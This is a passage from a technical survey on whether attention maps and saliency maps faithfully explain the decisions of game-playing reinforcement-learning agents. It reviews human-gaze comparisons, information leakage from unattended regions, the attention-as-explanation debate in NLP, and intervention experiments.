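Some of the matches have simple explanations. A gaze that reaches the edge of an image has to turn back, which probably accounts for many of the model's reversals. Its preference for horizontal and vertical movement probably reflects how photographs are laid out, since it didn't show this preference on artificial images of a single digit among letters. These causes also affect human gaze to some extent, but people also avoid diagonal eye movements because they take more muscular effort, a constraint the model doesn't have.

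Models trained on the same task from different random starting points also differed in where they looked. Given the same history of looks, they chose next points that were on average at least 20% of the image's width apart. Their accuracy at recognising objects varied by only about 0.3 percentage points, so several ways of looking evidently work equally well, and an agent can look in different places than people do without missing anything it needs.

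An agent can match one measure of human gaze very closely and still do worse than people at the task. In *Gazing at Rewards*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) built an agent that searches an array of objects and clicks on valuable ones. Its vision blurs away from the centre of gaze, as human vision does. It never trained on human eye movements, yet its gaze jumped 4.06 degrees on average, compared with 4.05 for people. The jumps became longer without the blurring, so the blurring explains part of the match. But across three versions of the task, people earned 84% to 93% of the best possible reward, while the agent earned 67% to 82%. Wang and colleagues also built in inhibition of return, so its presence is weak evidence of what the agent learned.

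### How much human gaze leaves out

Using gaze as a yardstick assumes that people decide on the basis of what they look at. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, tested this on all 20 games in Atari-HEAD. They trained networks to predict the players' actions, and compared networks that received different kinds of information:

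- The peripheral image is everything more than about 6 degrees from the player's gaze. To remove it, they replaced those pixels with an average frame.
- The gaze maps are extra inputs that mark where the player was looking.
- The past states are three earlier moments from the preceding 2.25 seconds.

They measured each loss relative to how far the network beat a simple guess, which was always to choose the game's most common action:

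$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the information} - \text{accuracy without it}}{\text{accuracy with the information} - \text{accuracy of the guess}}.$$

For example, suppose the guess is right 40% of the time and the full network 70%. If removing the periphery lowers the network's accuracy to 59.4%, it has lost 10.6 of its 30 points of advantage, or about 35%. They tested each removal with several combinations of the other inputs, which gives a range of median losses:

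| Information removed | Median loss across 20 games |
|---|---|
| Peripheral image | 35.3–43.9% |
| Past states | 1.5–15.5% |
| Gaze maps | 2.1–2.8% |

Removing the periphery reduced accuracy in every game. Adding gaze maps to the network that already had the full image and past states made its predictions worse in five of the 20 games.

Players can act on things they aren't looking at directly. In one frame from Space Invaders, the player was looking at the aliens while the cannon sat under a shield, well away from the centre of gaze. The player moved right to get clear of the shield. Every network that received the periphery predicted this move. The networks without it predicted that the player would fire, as would someone who saw only the gaze point.

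What people look at may still be important despite these numbers. Removing the gaze maps leaves the image intact, so the small loss shows only that knowing where the player is looking adds little to seeing the whole screen. The central region covers about 9% of the screen, yet networks limited to it, with gaze maps and past states, kept nearly two thirds of their advantage over the guess, so it is much more informative for its area than the rest. Krauss and Yairi did not test networks that saw only the periphery.

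The periphery's contribution also includes more than peripheral vision. A player who glanced at the cannon a second ago remembers where it is, and a network can get the same information from the current image. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge this and consider the 15.5% loss the best guide to the role of the past, because it comes from networks that had no periphery. A network might also use peripheral cues that merely correlate with what the player did. The experiment does show that information far from the current gaze point helps predict what people do. Psychologists use the term "covert attention" for attending to something without looking at it, which an eye tracker can't record.

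In an earlier experiment, reported in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) tried to recover this missing part by training a network to select the small share of each frame that best predicted a player's action. They then trained reinforcement learning agents on six games with different masks. Agents that received only the selected areas, an average of 16% of the feature map, scored slightly higher on average than agents that received everything.

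Agents that received an equal share of the map chosen by predicted human gaze did poorly in all six games, even though the prediction included gaze from the previous three seconds. In five of the games, they learned less well than agents that received everything except the areas selected for predicting actions. People also have peripheral vision and memory, so they can play without looking at everything they need, but an agent that receives only the areas where people look, in four recent frames, evidently can't.

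### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map that matches human gaze is plausible, because it highlights things a competent player might need, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the agent used. For example, Guo and colleagues used a network to predict human gaze from the game frames alone, with no connection to any agent. Its output could be laid over any agent's play and would match human gaze better than the agents' own maps did, but it would contain no information about how that agent chose its actions.

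Readers can also misread a policy even when its attention map looks plausible. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents had human-looking maps but apparently followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Conversely, the racing agent that steers by watching the smaller patch of grass would score badly on any comparison with human gaze, although its map shows exactly which region it used.

Comparing an agent's attention with human gaze is useful for deciding what to investigate. Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the frames where the agent's attention differs most from human attention, forming a hypothesis about the cause, and testing it by changing the game. For example, if an agent in Montezuma's Revenge seems to have missed an enemy, a researcher can remove the enemy from the frame and check whether the agent acts differently.

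## How information from unattended regions reaches the decision

An enemy can affect the agent's next move even when the attention map is dark over it. The exclusion claim, that a dark region did not influence the decision, is the weakest conclusion an observer might draw from a map, but it can still be false. Information can travel from a dark region to the decision by several routes, and the usual tests check only some of them.

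### Small weights across the whole map

With soft attention, small contributions from many low-weight cells can add up. Suppose a head in Seaquest puts 90% of its weight on the submarine and spreads the rest evenly over the other 539 cells, so each of those cells has a weight of about 0.00019. Each cell's content numbers come from an LSTM and lie between −1 and 1, so one low-weight cell barely changes the head's answer. But if one of those numbers is 1 wherever there is an enemy and 0 elsewhere, ten enemies covering 40 low-weight cells add 0.0074 to the answer, which a later layer could learn to multiply by 100.

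Mott and colleagues tested whether their trained agents depended on these small contributions. They set every weight below a fraction $t$ of the largest weight to zero, then rescaled the remaining weights so that they still summed to 1:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij} & \text{if } A_{ij} \ge t \cdot \max(A) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad A'_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sum_{i',j'} \tilde{A}_{i'j'}}.$$

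With $t = 0.1$, the cutoff in the example is 0.09. All 539 dark cells drop out and the submarine gets the full weight.

The agents played each of four games 15 times with this cutoff and 15 times without it. With the cutoff, they scored 88% ± 11% as much in Breakout, 89% ± 13% in Ms Pacman, 98% ± 12% in Space Invaders and 116% ± 29% in Seaquest. None of these is a clear drop, so the agents probably got little information from the faintest cells. But with so few plays, the results would also fit a real loss of a fifth of the score in Breakout or Ms Pacman.

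The cutoff is relative to the brightest cell, so the test is weak for heads that spread their attention. If a head's largest weight is 0.004 and every other cell has about 0.0018, the cutoff is 0.0004 and removes none of the 540 cells. Some heads in Ms Pacman and Space Invaders were diffuse, and scores in those games may have stayed steady partly because the cutoff removed so little. Mott and colleagues do not report what share of the screen was left.

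### Mixing before attention

The cutoff removes dark cells, but a bright cell may already contain information from outside the spot where the map displays it. The published layer sizes show how far that information can travel:

1. After the convolutional layers, each cell has a window 20 pixels wide, and neighbouring windows start 8 pixels apart.
2. The convolutional LSTM combines each cell with its immediate neighbours, which widens the window to 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels.
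3. The LSTM also reads what those neighbours remembered from the previous step, when each of them already covered 36 pixels. Every step back therefore adds another 8 pixels on each side.

A frame from $k$ steps ago can influence a cell through a window $36 + 16k$ pixels wide. The map displays that cell as a spot 8 pixels wide, so even the current frame reaches it from an area about 20 times as large as the spot. The grid has 27 rows, and within about 25 steps information can get from any cell to any other. The agent chooses an action once every four game frames, so 25 steps last 100 frames, or 1.7 seconds. (The main text of the paper mentions three convolutional layers where its appendix lists two. A third would widen the windows further.)

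Suppose a fish appears ten cells to the right of the submarine. Nine steps later, the submarine's cell can contain a number that indicates a fish on the right. A head that attends only to the submarine can then pass this information on, so the agent turns and fires while the attention map shows no attention on the fish. Setting the weight of the fish's cell to zero changes nothing, because the agent gets the information from the submarine's cell. The agent would therefore pass the thresholding test even though the map leaves out the fish that caused its action.

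This is an upper limit rather than a measurement. To cross the screen, the information has to persist through many updates in cells that also have to represent their own surroundings. The agent could get the same information sooner by attending to the fish directly, so training does little to encourage the slower route. Mixing over two or three cells is much more likely, since it happens immediately and requires no special learning.

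Mott and colleagues ran a second check that covers some of this mixing. They applied the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to the last frame of a run of more than 200 frames. Because the blur alters the image itself, the resulting saliency map captures any effect of the current frame, including effects that pass through a neighbouring cell. In Ms Pacman, the saliency map lined up well with the attention map. If pixels far from the attention map's bright regions had been affecting the action, they should have shown up in the saliency map.

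But the earlier frames stayed sharp. In the fish example, blurring the fish in the last frame would leave its older trace in the submarine's cell intact. The comparison was also made by eye, without measuring overlap, and it used probabilities instead of logits, which hides changes when the agent is confident. With two actions, shrinking the gap between their logits from 6 to 5 lowers the preferred action's probability only from 0.998 to 0.993.

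A stricter test would alter a dark region in the last 25 frames and rerun the vision core on them, while holding the queries and the policy core's memory fixed. Any change in the action probabilities could then come only from mixing or small weights.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers who study language models debated the same problem in 2019, using models built much like this agent. A text classifier, for example, gives each word of a film review a hidden state, then uses an attention-weighted sum of these states to decide whether the review is positive. The usual encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards, so every hidden state can contain information from every word.

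Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither usually held. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006.

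To measure agreement, they ranked the words by attention and again by how strongly the output responded to small changes in each word. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. They repeated this with a simpler encoder that processes every word separately:

| Task | Bidirectional LSTM | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
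| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Attention weights match the importance of words much better when the encoder doesn't mix information between words. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the mismatch, because the model computes weights for hidden states that depend on the whole text, but people read those weights as if they applied to single words.

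Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, with the rest of the model fixed. The existence of such weights doesn't show that any trained model would produce them, or that the original weights are meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that models hardly needed attention for some of the tasks, and concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On news articles, giving all words equal weight lowered accuracy (F1 score) from 0.964 to 0.960.

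They then trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. This partly worked. On film reviews, such a model matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention weights, though they could not be made as different as in the separate searches.

Their most informative experiment gave attention weights from the trained LSTM to a simple network that processes each word separately. On hospital notes about diabetes, the network reached an F1 score of 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently picked out informative words, even though the LSTM's hidden states had mixed information from different words.

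Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, examined the mixing directly by running the classifier on the hidden state of one word at a time. On news articles, a single word's state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887. Almost any word's state was enough because the encoder had copied the information needed for the classification into nearly every position. Moving the attention to other words therefore makes little difference to the prediction.

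As a remedy, they added a penalty during training that keeps each hidden state close to its own word. These are the results on film reviews, with the loss of F1 score when they shuffled the trained weights:

| Model | F1 score | Loss after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 88.3 | 13.4 |
| One layer, with penalty | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Three layers | 88.5 | 1.4 |
| Three layers, with penalty | 87.9 | 21.3 |

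The penalty makes the prediction depend far more on where the attention goes. Extra layers make it depend less, presumably because they further mix information from different words. Tutek and Šnajder call the penalty a step forward but not a guarantee.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models to attend differently on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not. Attention seems easiest to replace in simple classification, where every hidden state can contain the answer.

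In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that a high attention weight doesn't show whether an input counts for or against the answer. When they removed the most attended part of the input, the model became more confident in its answer for 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, cut these figures to 2%, 3% and 6%.

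These studies support the main points of both sides. Trained attention weights are not arbitrary, but when the encoder mixes information across words, the weights show which hidden states the model combined, and that can differ a lot from which words mattered.

The agent of Mott and colleagues also takes a weighted sum over the outputs of an encoder that mixes information between positions, so the warning applies to it. Its encoder probably mixes less, because it passes information between neighbouring cells one step at a time, while a bidirectional LSTM connects all the words in one pass. A text classifier also makes only one decision per text, whereas an agent needs a new decision at every step, and information from distant parts of the screen arrives late. Facts that change slowly, such as how many enemies are left, could still reach every cell.

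In such an agent, each cell's value includes fixed position numbers, so shuffling the weights would give the policy core wrong positions. This would almost certainly disturb the agent's play, even if every cell contained the same content. A fair version of the shuffling experiment would shuffle only the weights on the content numbers.

### Rejected patches that change the winners

In the ten-patch agent of Tang and colleagues, information from unattended patches can't reach the controller through small weights or mixed features, because the controller receives only the coordinates of the winning patches. But the agent chooses those ten by comparing all 529 patches, and the 519 it rejects supply 98% of the votes that decide the choice.

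Suppose a racing image has three patches and the agent keeps one. Each row below shows how a patch divides its vote among the grass, the road edge and the marker at a bend. Only the grass changes between the two frames:

| Voting patch | Votes before (grass, edge, marker) | Votes after (grass, edge, marker) |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Road edge | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
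| Marker | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Total | 0.3, 1.3, **1.4** | 0.3, **1.6**, 1.1 |

The grass ranks last both times, and neither the road edge nor the marker changes in appearance. Yet the top-ranked patch switches from the marker to the road edge, so the controller receives different coordinates and may steer differently. An observer who sees only the top-ranked patch cannot tell that the grass caused the switch.

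One patch can shift each total by at most 1, so changing a single patch affects which ten are selected only when the totals around tenth place are close. Changing the whole background can have a large effect. For example, replacing the grass with random noise moved all ten selected patches away from the road.

SPIRL, the agent that keeps hard-to-reconstruct patches, similarly depends on the patches it rejects, because changing one can make its neighbours easier or harder to reconstruct.

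Hard selection therefore supports only the claim that, for given coordinates and memory, nothing else in the current frame affects the action, but the coordinates themselves can depend on every pixel.

### Memory of earlier glimpses

An agent with a movable retina avoids this dependence, because it chooses its gaze point before the frame arrives. Let $\rho(x, l)$ be the glimpse of frame $x$ at location $l$. For an agent like the Recurrent Attention Model of Mnih and colleagues, the probability of an action satisfies

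$$p(a_t \mid x_{1:t},\, l_{0:t-1}) = p\big(a_t \mid \rho(x_1, l_0), \dots, \rho(x_t, l_{t-1}),\, l_{0:t-1}\big).$$

The action depends only on the glimpses and locations so far. If the agent's memory is held fixed, changing the current frame outside the current glimpse does not change the action probabilities. This follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

The guarantee covers the whole series of glimpses, though, and a map usually shows only the latest one. In the game of Catch, an agent might follow the ball for six steps, work out where it will land, and then look at its paddle while moving it there. On the seventh frame, the gaze marker is on the paddle and the ball is outside the sharp part of the retina, but the ball still determines which way the paddle moves. The exclusion claim therefore holds only if everything the agent has looked at since the start of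 the game counts as attended.

Memory can also take in information that never passes through the attention map. In Mott and colleagues' agent, the policy core receives the previous action and reward directly, so if a torpedo destroys a fish in an unattended part of the screen, the agent can infer from the reward that the fish is gone.

### The chosen location as a code

A selector that receives the whole image can choose the action itself and encode that choice in the location it selects. In a game with three actions, for example, the selector could compute the best move from the full screen, then select a patch of empty sky at the top left to signal "left", at the top middle for "stay" or at the top right for "right". The controller would only have to learn which action each position stands for. The attention map would show a patch of sky, although everything that determined the action was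 elsewhere on the screen.

This happens in practice. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods in which a selector keeps a few pixels of an image and a predictor has to classify the image from those pixels. The methods train both networks together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big],$$

where $s$ marks the selected pixels, $m(x,s)$ is the image with all other pixels masked, $q_{\text{pred}}$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class $y$, and $R(s)$ penalises large selections. Nothing in this objective requires the predictor to use what the pixels show. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution selects at most one pixel. Its position alone can then identify the class.

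EVAL-X, a separate model, evaluated real selectors on handwritten digits. It was trained on random selections of about half the pixels, so it could not learn a selector's code. An ordinary network given the full image scored 97.8%.

| Selection method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

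No single pixel's value is enough to identify a digit 96% of the time. L2X's selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose, and the judge could do little better than guess. Training a new predictor on the same selections would not have exposed this, because it could learn the code too.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections and then trains the selector to work with that predictor. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked its selections first or joint first for nearly every image, while the other methods chose regions that made little medical sense.

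Jethani and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which the selector leaves out an input that determines which other inputs matter. In Seaquest, a player uses the oxygen gauge to decide whether to go up for air or keep fighting. A selector could use the gauge to choose whether to pass the surface or the nearest enemy to the controller. The controller would then play correctly without receiving the gauge, and the gauge would never appear on the map. On three artificial datasets with a deciding input of this kind, L2X selected that input in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47%, and REAL-X in every case.

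Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such codes in models that highlight part of a text and classify it from the highlighted words. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles in four categories, it predicted the models' decisions 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it predicted one model's decisions 54% of the time and another's 69%.

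They note that this doesn't prove the models used the pattern. A pattern can correlate with a decision because both depend on the scene, just as a patch on a left-hand bend goes with steering left. The same experiment would be useless for the ten-patch agent, because its controller gets only coordinates from the frame. For that agent, the question is whether a coordinate reliably indicates a certain kind of object there.

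The ten-patch agent can select about $4 \times 10^{20}$ combinations of patches, more than enough to encode which of DoomTakeCover's three actions to take. The reward also trains the voting and the controller together, as in the digit experiments that produced codes. But the voting has only 1,184 parameters and no information about position, so it is unlikely to compute a good move and signal it by selecting an arbitrary place on the screen. The patches could still carry a simpler signal. When few fireballs are in view, spare patches may land on the portrait in the status panel, and the controller could learn to treat this as a sign that there is little to dodge.

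SPIRL's selector never learns from the game's reward, so its training doesn't push it to encode an action. The Recurrent Attention Model computes both the gaze point and the action from the same memory, so the gaze point can't give the action network any information that the memory did not already contain.

Results from the image-recognition model of Hassler and colleagues allow a rough version of the EVAL-X check. A network trained with random gaze scored 2.6 points higher when it used the gaze learned by another model. It had never adapted to that gaze, so the learned gaze does find better views. The model that learned the gaze scored a further 2.2 points higher with it. That difference could come from a code, but ordinary adaptation to familiar views seems more likely.

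### Closing the routes

Cutting off small attention weights is the easiest fix because it needs no retraining. The agent can always play with the cutoff applied, and the map can show only the cells above it, though the agent may score lower. Training with hard attention from the start can lower the score far more. In Seaquest, the hard-attention agent of Sorokin and colleagues scored about 40% as much as the soft-attention one.

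Designers can prevent mixing by using filters that don't overlap, as Pham and Cangelosi do, and by placing any recurrent memory after the attention layer. The agent then needs several frames as input to detect movement. How much performance drops depends on how much context the task requires. Jain and Wallace's encoder that kept words separate was about as accurate as the LSTM at classification but much worse at answering questions. Tutek and Šnajder's penalty is a milder option that lowered performance on film reviews by about one point, and a designer could apply a similar penalty to the cells of an image.

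Even with hard selection, information from unselected patches can also reach the controller if it receives richer features than coordinates. Tang and colleagues suggest replacing the coordinates with the output of convolutional layers centred on each chosen patch. They point out that large receptive fields would then supply information from the wider image, which would help the controller but weaken the claim that unselected patches don't affect the decision.

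If each patch were scored only by its own content, without votes from the others, a change to a rejected patch could affect the selection only by lifting that patch into the top ten. However, the agent could no longer judge a patch by how it compares with the rest of the scene. Choosing the location before the frame arrives prevents the frame's unattended regions from affecting the choice at all, but the agent reacts a step late to anything new, and its gaze is hard to train.

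Memory is the hardest route to remove, because an agent with a narrow view usually needs it. One compromise is to give the agent a short, fixed history that a map can display in full. Gilmour and colleagues' Pong agent played perfectly with only its last four partial views, but Khamesian and Malek's patch-based agent failed at CarRacing without a memory.

Training the controller on random selections, as REAL-X does, would prevent it from learning a code. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way was 4 points less accurate than one that saw the full image. The gap would probably be much larger for a game-playing agent. A random half of a digit's pixels is usually enough to recognise it, but ten random patches out of 529 would miss the ball in most frames of Pong, so the controller would have little to learn from.

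## Whether attention explains the action: interventions and user studies

If no information leaked in from outside the attended region, that region would contain everything the agent used, but we still wouldn't know what the agent did with it. Researchers usually infer this by watching the attention map and picking the explanation that seems to fit best.

### 46 claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often anyone had tested these explanations. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an Atari agent's behaviour. They count built-in attention maps as one kind of saliency map. The 11 papers made 46 claims:

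| How the map was made | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims backed by an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbing the image | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

One of the three experiments tested whether a Ms Pacman agent had memorised its route. The researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. In another, they turned a formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, which no longer worked. In the third, they suspected that a Seaquest agent didn't understand its oxygen gauge, so they watched it play several more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

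The untested claims include eight by Greydanus and colleagues, among them their explanation that the Pong agent hardly needs to watch the ball because the game is deterministic. Atrey and colleagues object that some of the claims they collected cannot be tested as worded, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy. The word "misunderstands" implies no specific behavior. The claim becomes testable if reworded as a prediction, for example that replacing the diver with an enemy leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

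Of the nine attention claims, five are by Mott and colleagues and four are by Nikulin and colleagues. The appendix lists a sixth claim by Mott and colleagues under perturbation because it rests on saliency maps of their Ms Pacman agent. The appendix marks all six of Mott and colleagues' claims as having no experiment, including those about trip wires in Space Invaders and Breakout and the scanning of paths in Ms Pacman.

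That is accurate for these claims, but the list leaves out the experiment in which Mott and colleagues injected fish to test a different claim, that the agent responds to the enemies it attends to. The zero in the table therefore means only that they ran no interventions on the explanations readers are most likely to remember.

### Claims that can turn out false

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

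$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \implies \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

A popular explanation of Breakout agents is that they aim for tunnels. A tunnel is a gap that lets the ball through to the top of the wall, where it scores quickly. This explanation assumes that bricks are salient, that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. Each assumption can be wrong on its own. For example, the bricks may be salient even though the agent has no representation of a tunnel, or the agent may recognise tunnels without aiming at them.

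The next step is to change the game in a way that should make no difference if the claim is true. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters pixels but not the underlying game. Blurring a spot is an example, and it can produce frames that the game would never show.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the concept in question. Moving a tunnel sideways still leaves a tunnel.
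- A "fat-hand" change alters the concept along with other things that matter. Moving the player to a new position is an example, since any change in behaviour could then have several causes.

They made their changes with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game then draws the frame as usual, so the agent receives an image that the game could produce.

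### A moved tunnel, a false score and a nearer enemy

They tested three claims on agents for Breakout and for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The agents used an ordinary convolutional network trained for 40 million steps with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. For each claim, they computed maps using gradients, blurring, and the masking of whole objects.

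To test the first claim, about tunnels, the researchers took a Breakout frame whose saliency map was bright at a gap in the bricks and shifted the whole wall sideways. The gap became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still did not follow the tunnel. Nor was the pattern preserved when they mirrored the bricks, either alone or together with the ball and paddle.

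The brightness therefore depended on the gap's position, not just its presence. This is good evidence against a general concept of a tunnel but weaker evidence about aiming, because the study measured saliency and did not report where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always digs on the same side could aim well there without learning anything about tunnels elsewhere.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One possible reason is that the agent had linked a rising score with reward. Another is that it used the score as a page number, looking up which move comes next on a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 runs of each for 1,000 steps:

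- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. But the saliency of the score display stayed almost the same as in normal play. The researchers then checked whether the reward departed from normal at the same times as the saliency did. These are the correlations:

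| Change to the score | Masking objects | Blurring | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 0.274 | −0.10 | |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text describes all but one of the correlations in the first column as statistically insignificant, but in the appendix only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion much, because even the largest correlation in the table, 0.286, accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

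The maps highlighted the score, and the agent did use it, since tampering with the score harmed its play. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score, and they looked much the same whether it was playing well or going to die early. The experiment doesn't settle the page-number explanation either, because a score that jumps around is unlike anything the agent saw in training and might have confused it for that reason.

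The third claim was that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. Enemies looked more salient when they were close. The researchers first measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved salient enemies nearer or further away. In this table of correlations, a negative number means that closer enemies were more salient:

| Enemy | Masking, normal play | Masking, enemy moved | Blurring, normal play | Blurring, enemy moved |
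|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the apparent relationship between an enemy's closeness and its salience was spurious. Their summary that the blurring method also showed no correlation is too strong, because in normal play it showed a modest and highly significant one for all five enemies. But this correlation strengthens their case for interventions. Someone who had only watched the agent play, even with careful statistics, would have concluded that closeness makes an enemy salient. When the researchers moved the enemies, the effect disappeared for four of the five.

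This test also concerns only saliency. It doesn't show whether the agent avoided enemies, and an agent could avoid them well while being equally sensitive to near and distant ones.

### What carries over to built-in attention

The case studies used feed-forward agents, which have no memory beyond the frames in their input, and maps computed after training. Atrey and colleagues included attention maps in their survey but not in their experiments. Their experiments therefore don't directly show that the results apply to agents with an attention bottleneck. That has to be argued, and the argument is stronger for some agents than for others.

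The score experiment applies to soft attention with almost no change. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, a head that reads the score would put its weight on the display whether it showed 40 or 3,000. The digits reach the policy through the content of the attended cells, which the attention map leaves out, so two identical maps can accompany quite different actions.

It doesn't apply to the ten-patch agent of Tang and colleagues, whose controller always chooses the same action given the same patch positions and memory.

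The tunnel experiment would probably also turn out differently for these two agents. The ten-patch agent's voting ignores position, so it should treat a tunnel much the same wherever it is. Mott and colleagues' agent can attend to locations as well as objects, so its attention to a tunnel could depend on where the tunnel is, as the saliency did. Splitting the agent's query into "what" and "where" parts would show whether it does, without moving any bricks.

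A built-in attention map records weights that the network used, so odd behaviour in it is less likely to come from the mapping method than odd behaviour in a saliency map.

Intervention experiments are harder with agents that have memory. Atrey and colleagues expect parts of their approach to work for recurrent agents but warn against repeated interventions, because these agents can remember earlier ones. Saving the agent's memory and restoring it before each trial would solve this problem. But when an intervention moves an object, the restored memory still contains the object's old position, so the agent may react to the sudden jump itself.

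### A trip wire as a testable claim

The trip wires in Space Invaders, the two attended spots that travel beside the ship, are a good candidate for this treatment. For the left-hand spot, the claim in the recommended form is:

$$\{\text{the spot left of the ship}\} \text{ is attended} \implies \text{agent has learned } \{\text{to detect a bullet there}\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{a move to the right}\}.$$

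The main rival explanation is that the agent follows the bullet all the way down and moves when it gets close, in which case the crossing would have no special role.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could save the game and the agent's memory at several hundred moments when a bullet is just above the spot. From each saved moment, the game would run forward several times, each time with a different change:

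| Change | If the crossing triggers the move | If the agent follows the bullet |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ship moves right after the crossing | Ship moves right at the same time |
| Bullet skips from above the spot to below it | Ship stays, or moves late | Ship moves on time |
| Agent reads the content one row higher | Ship moves early | Ship moves at the usual time |

Runs with the bullet removed would show how often the ship moves right anyway.

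With the second change, a skipping bullet looks unnatural, and information about it may leak into the attended cell from neighbouring cells without the bullet crossing that cell. The third change avoids both problems because it doesn't alter the image. It shifts the head's weights up by one row, or 8 pixels, so if bullets fall 4 pixels per step, the ship should move two steps early. The shift should apply only to the content numbers, because otherwise the policy would receive position numbers that place the bullet higher up.

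### Following attention through training

Beylier and colleagues respond to the criticism that only 7% of such claims had been tested. They measure how an agent's attention is divided among objects instead of interpreting single frames. They track this division through training, then check it against the agent's behaviour. "Attention" again means saliency computed after training, mainly by relevance propagation.

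For an object $o$ that covers the pixels $P_o$, they compute

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R^{(k)}_p(x).$$

Here $X$ is a fixed set of 50 inputs and $S$ is the set of neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output. $R_k$ is the contribution of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R^{(k)}_p$ is the contribution of pixel $p$ to that neuron. Suppose two neurons contribute 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball's pixels supply half of the first and a quarter of the second. The ball's share is then $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. Because the inputs are fixed, any change in the shares must come from what the network has learned.

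In Breakout, attention moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle early in training, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. The four algorithms then diverged: DQN, QR-DQN (a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns), A2C and PPO. Only DQN and QR-DQN put about 60% of their attention on the bricks and failed when the bricks changed colour.

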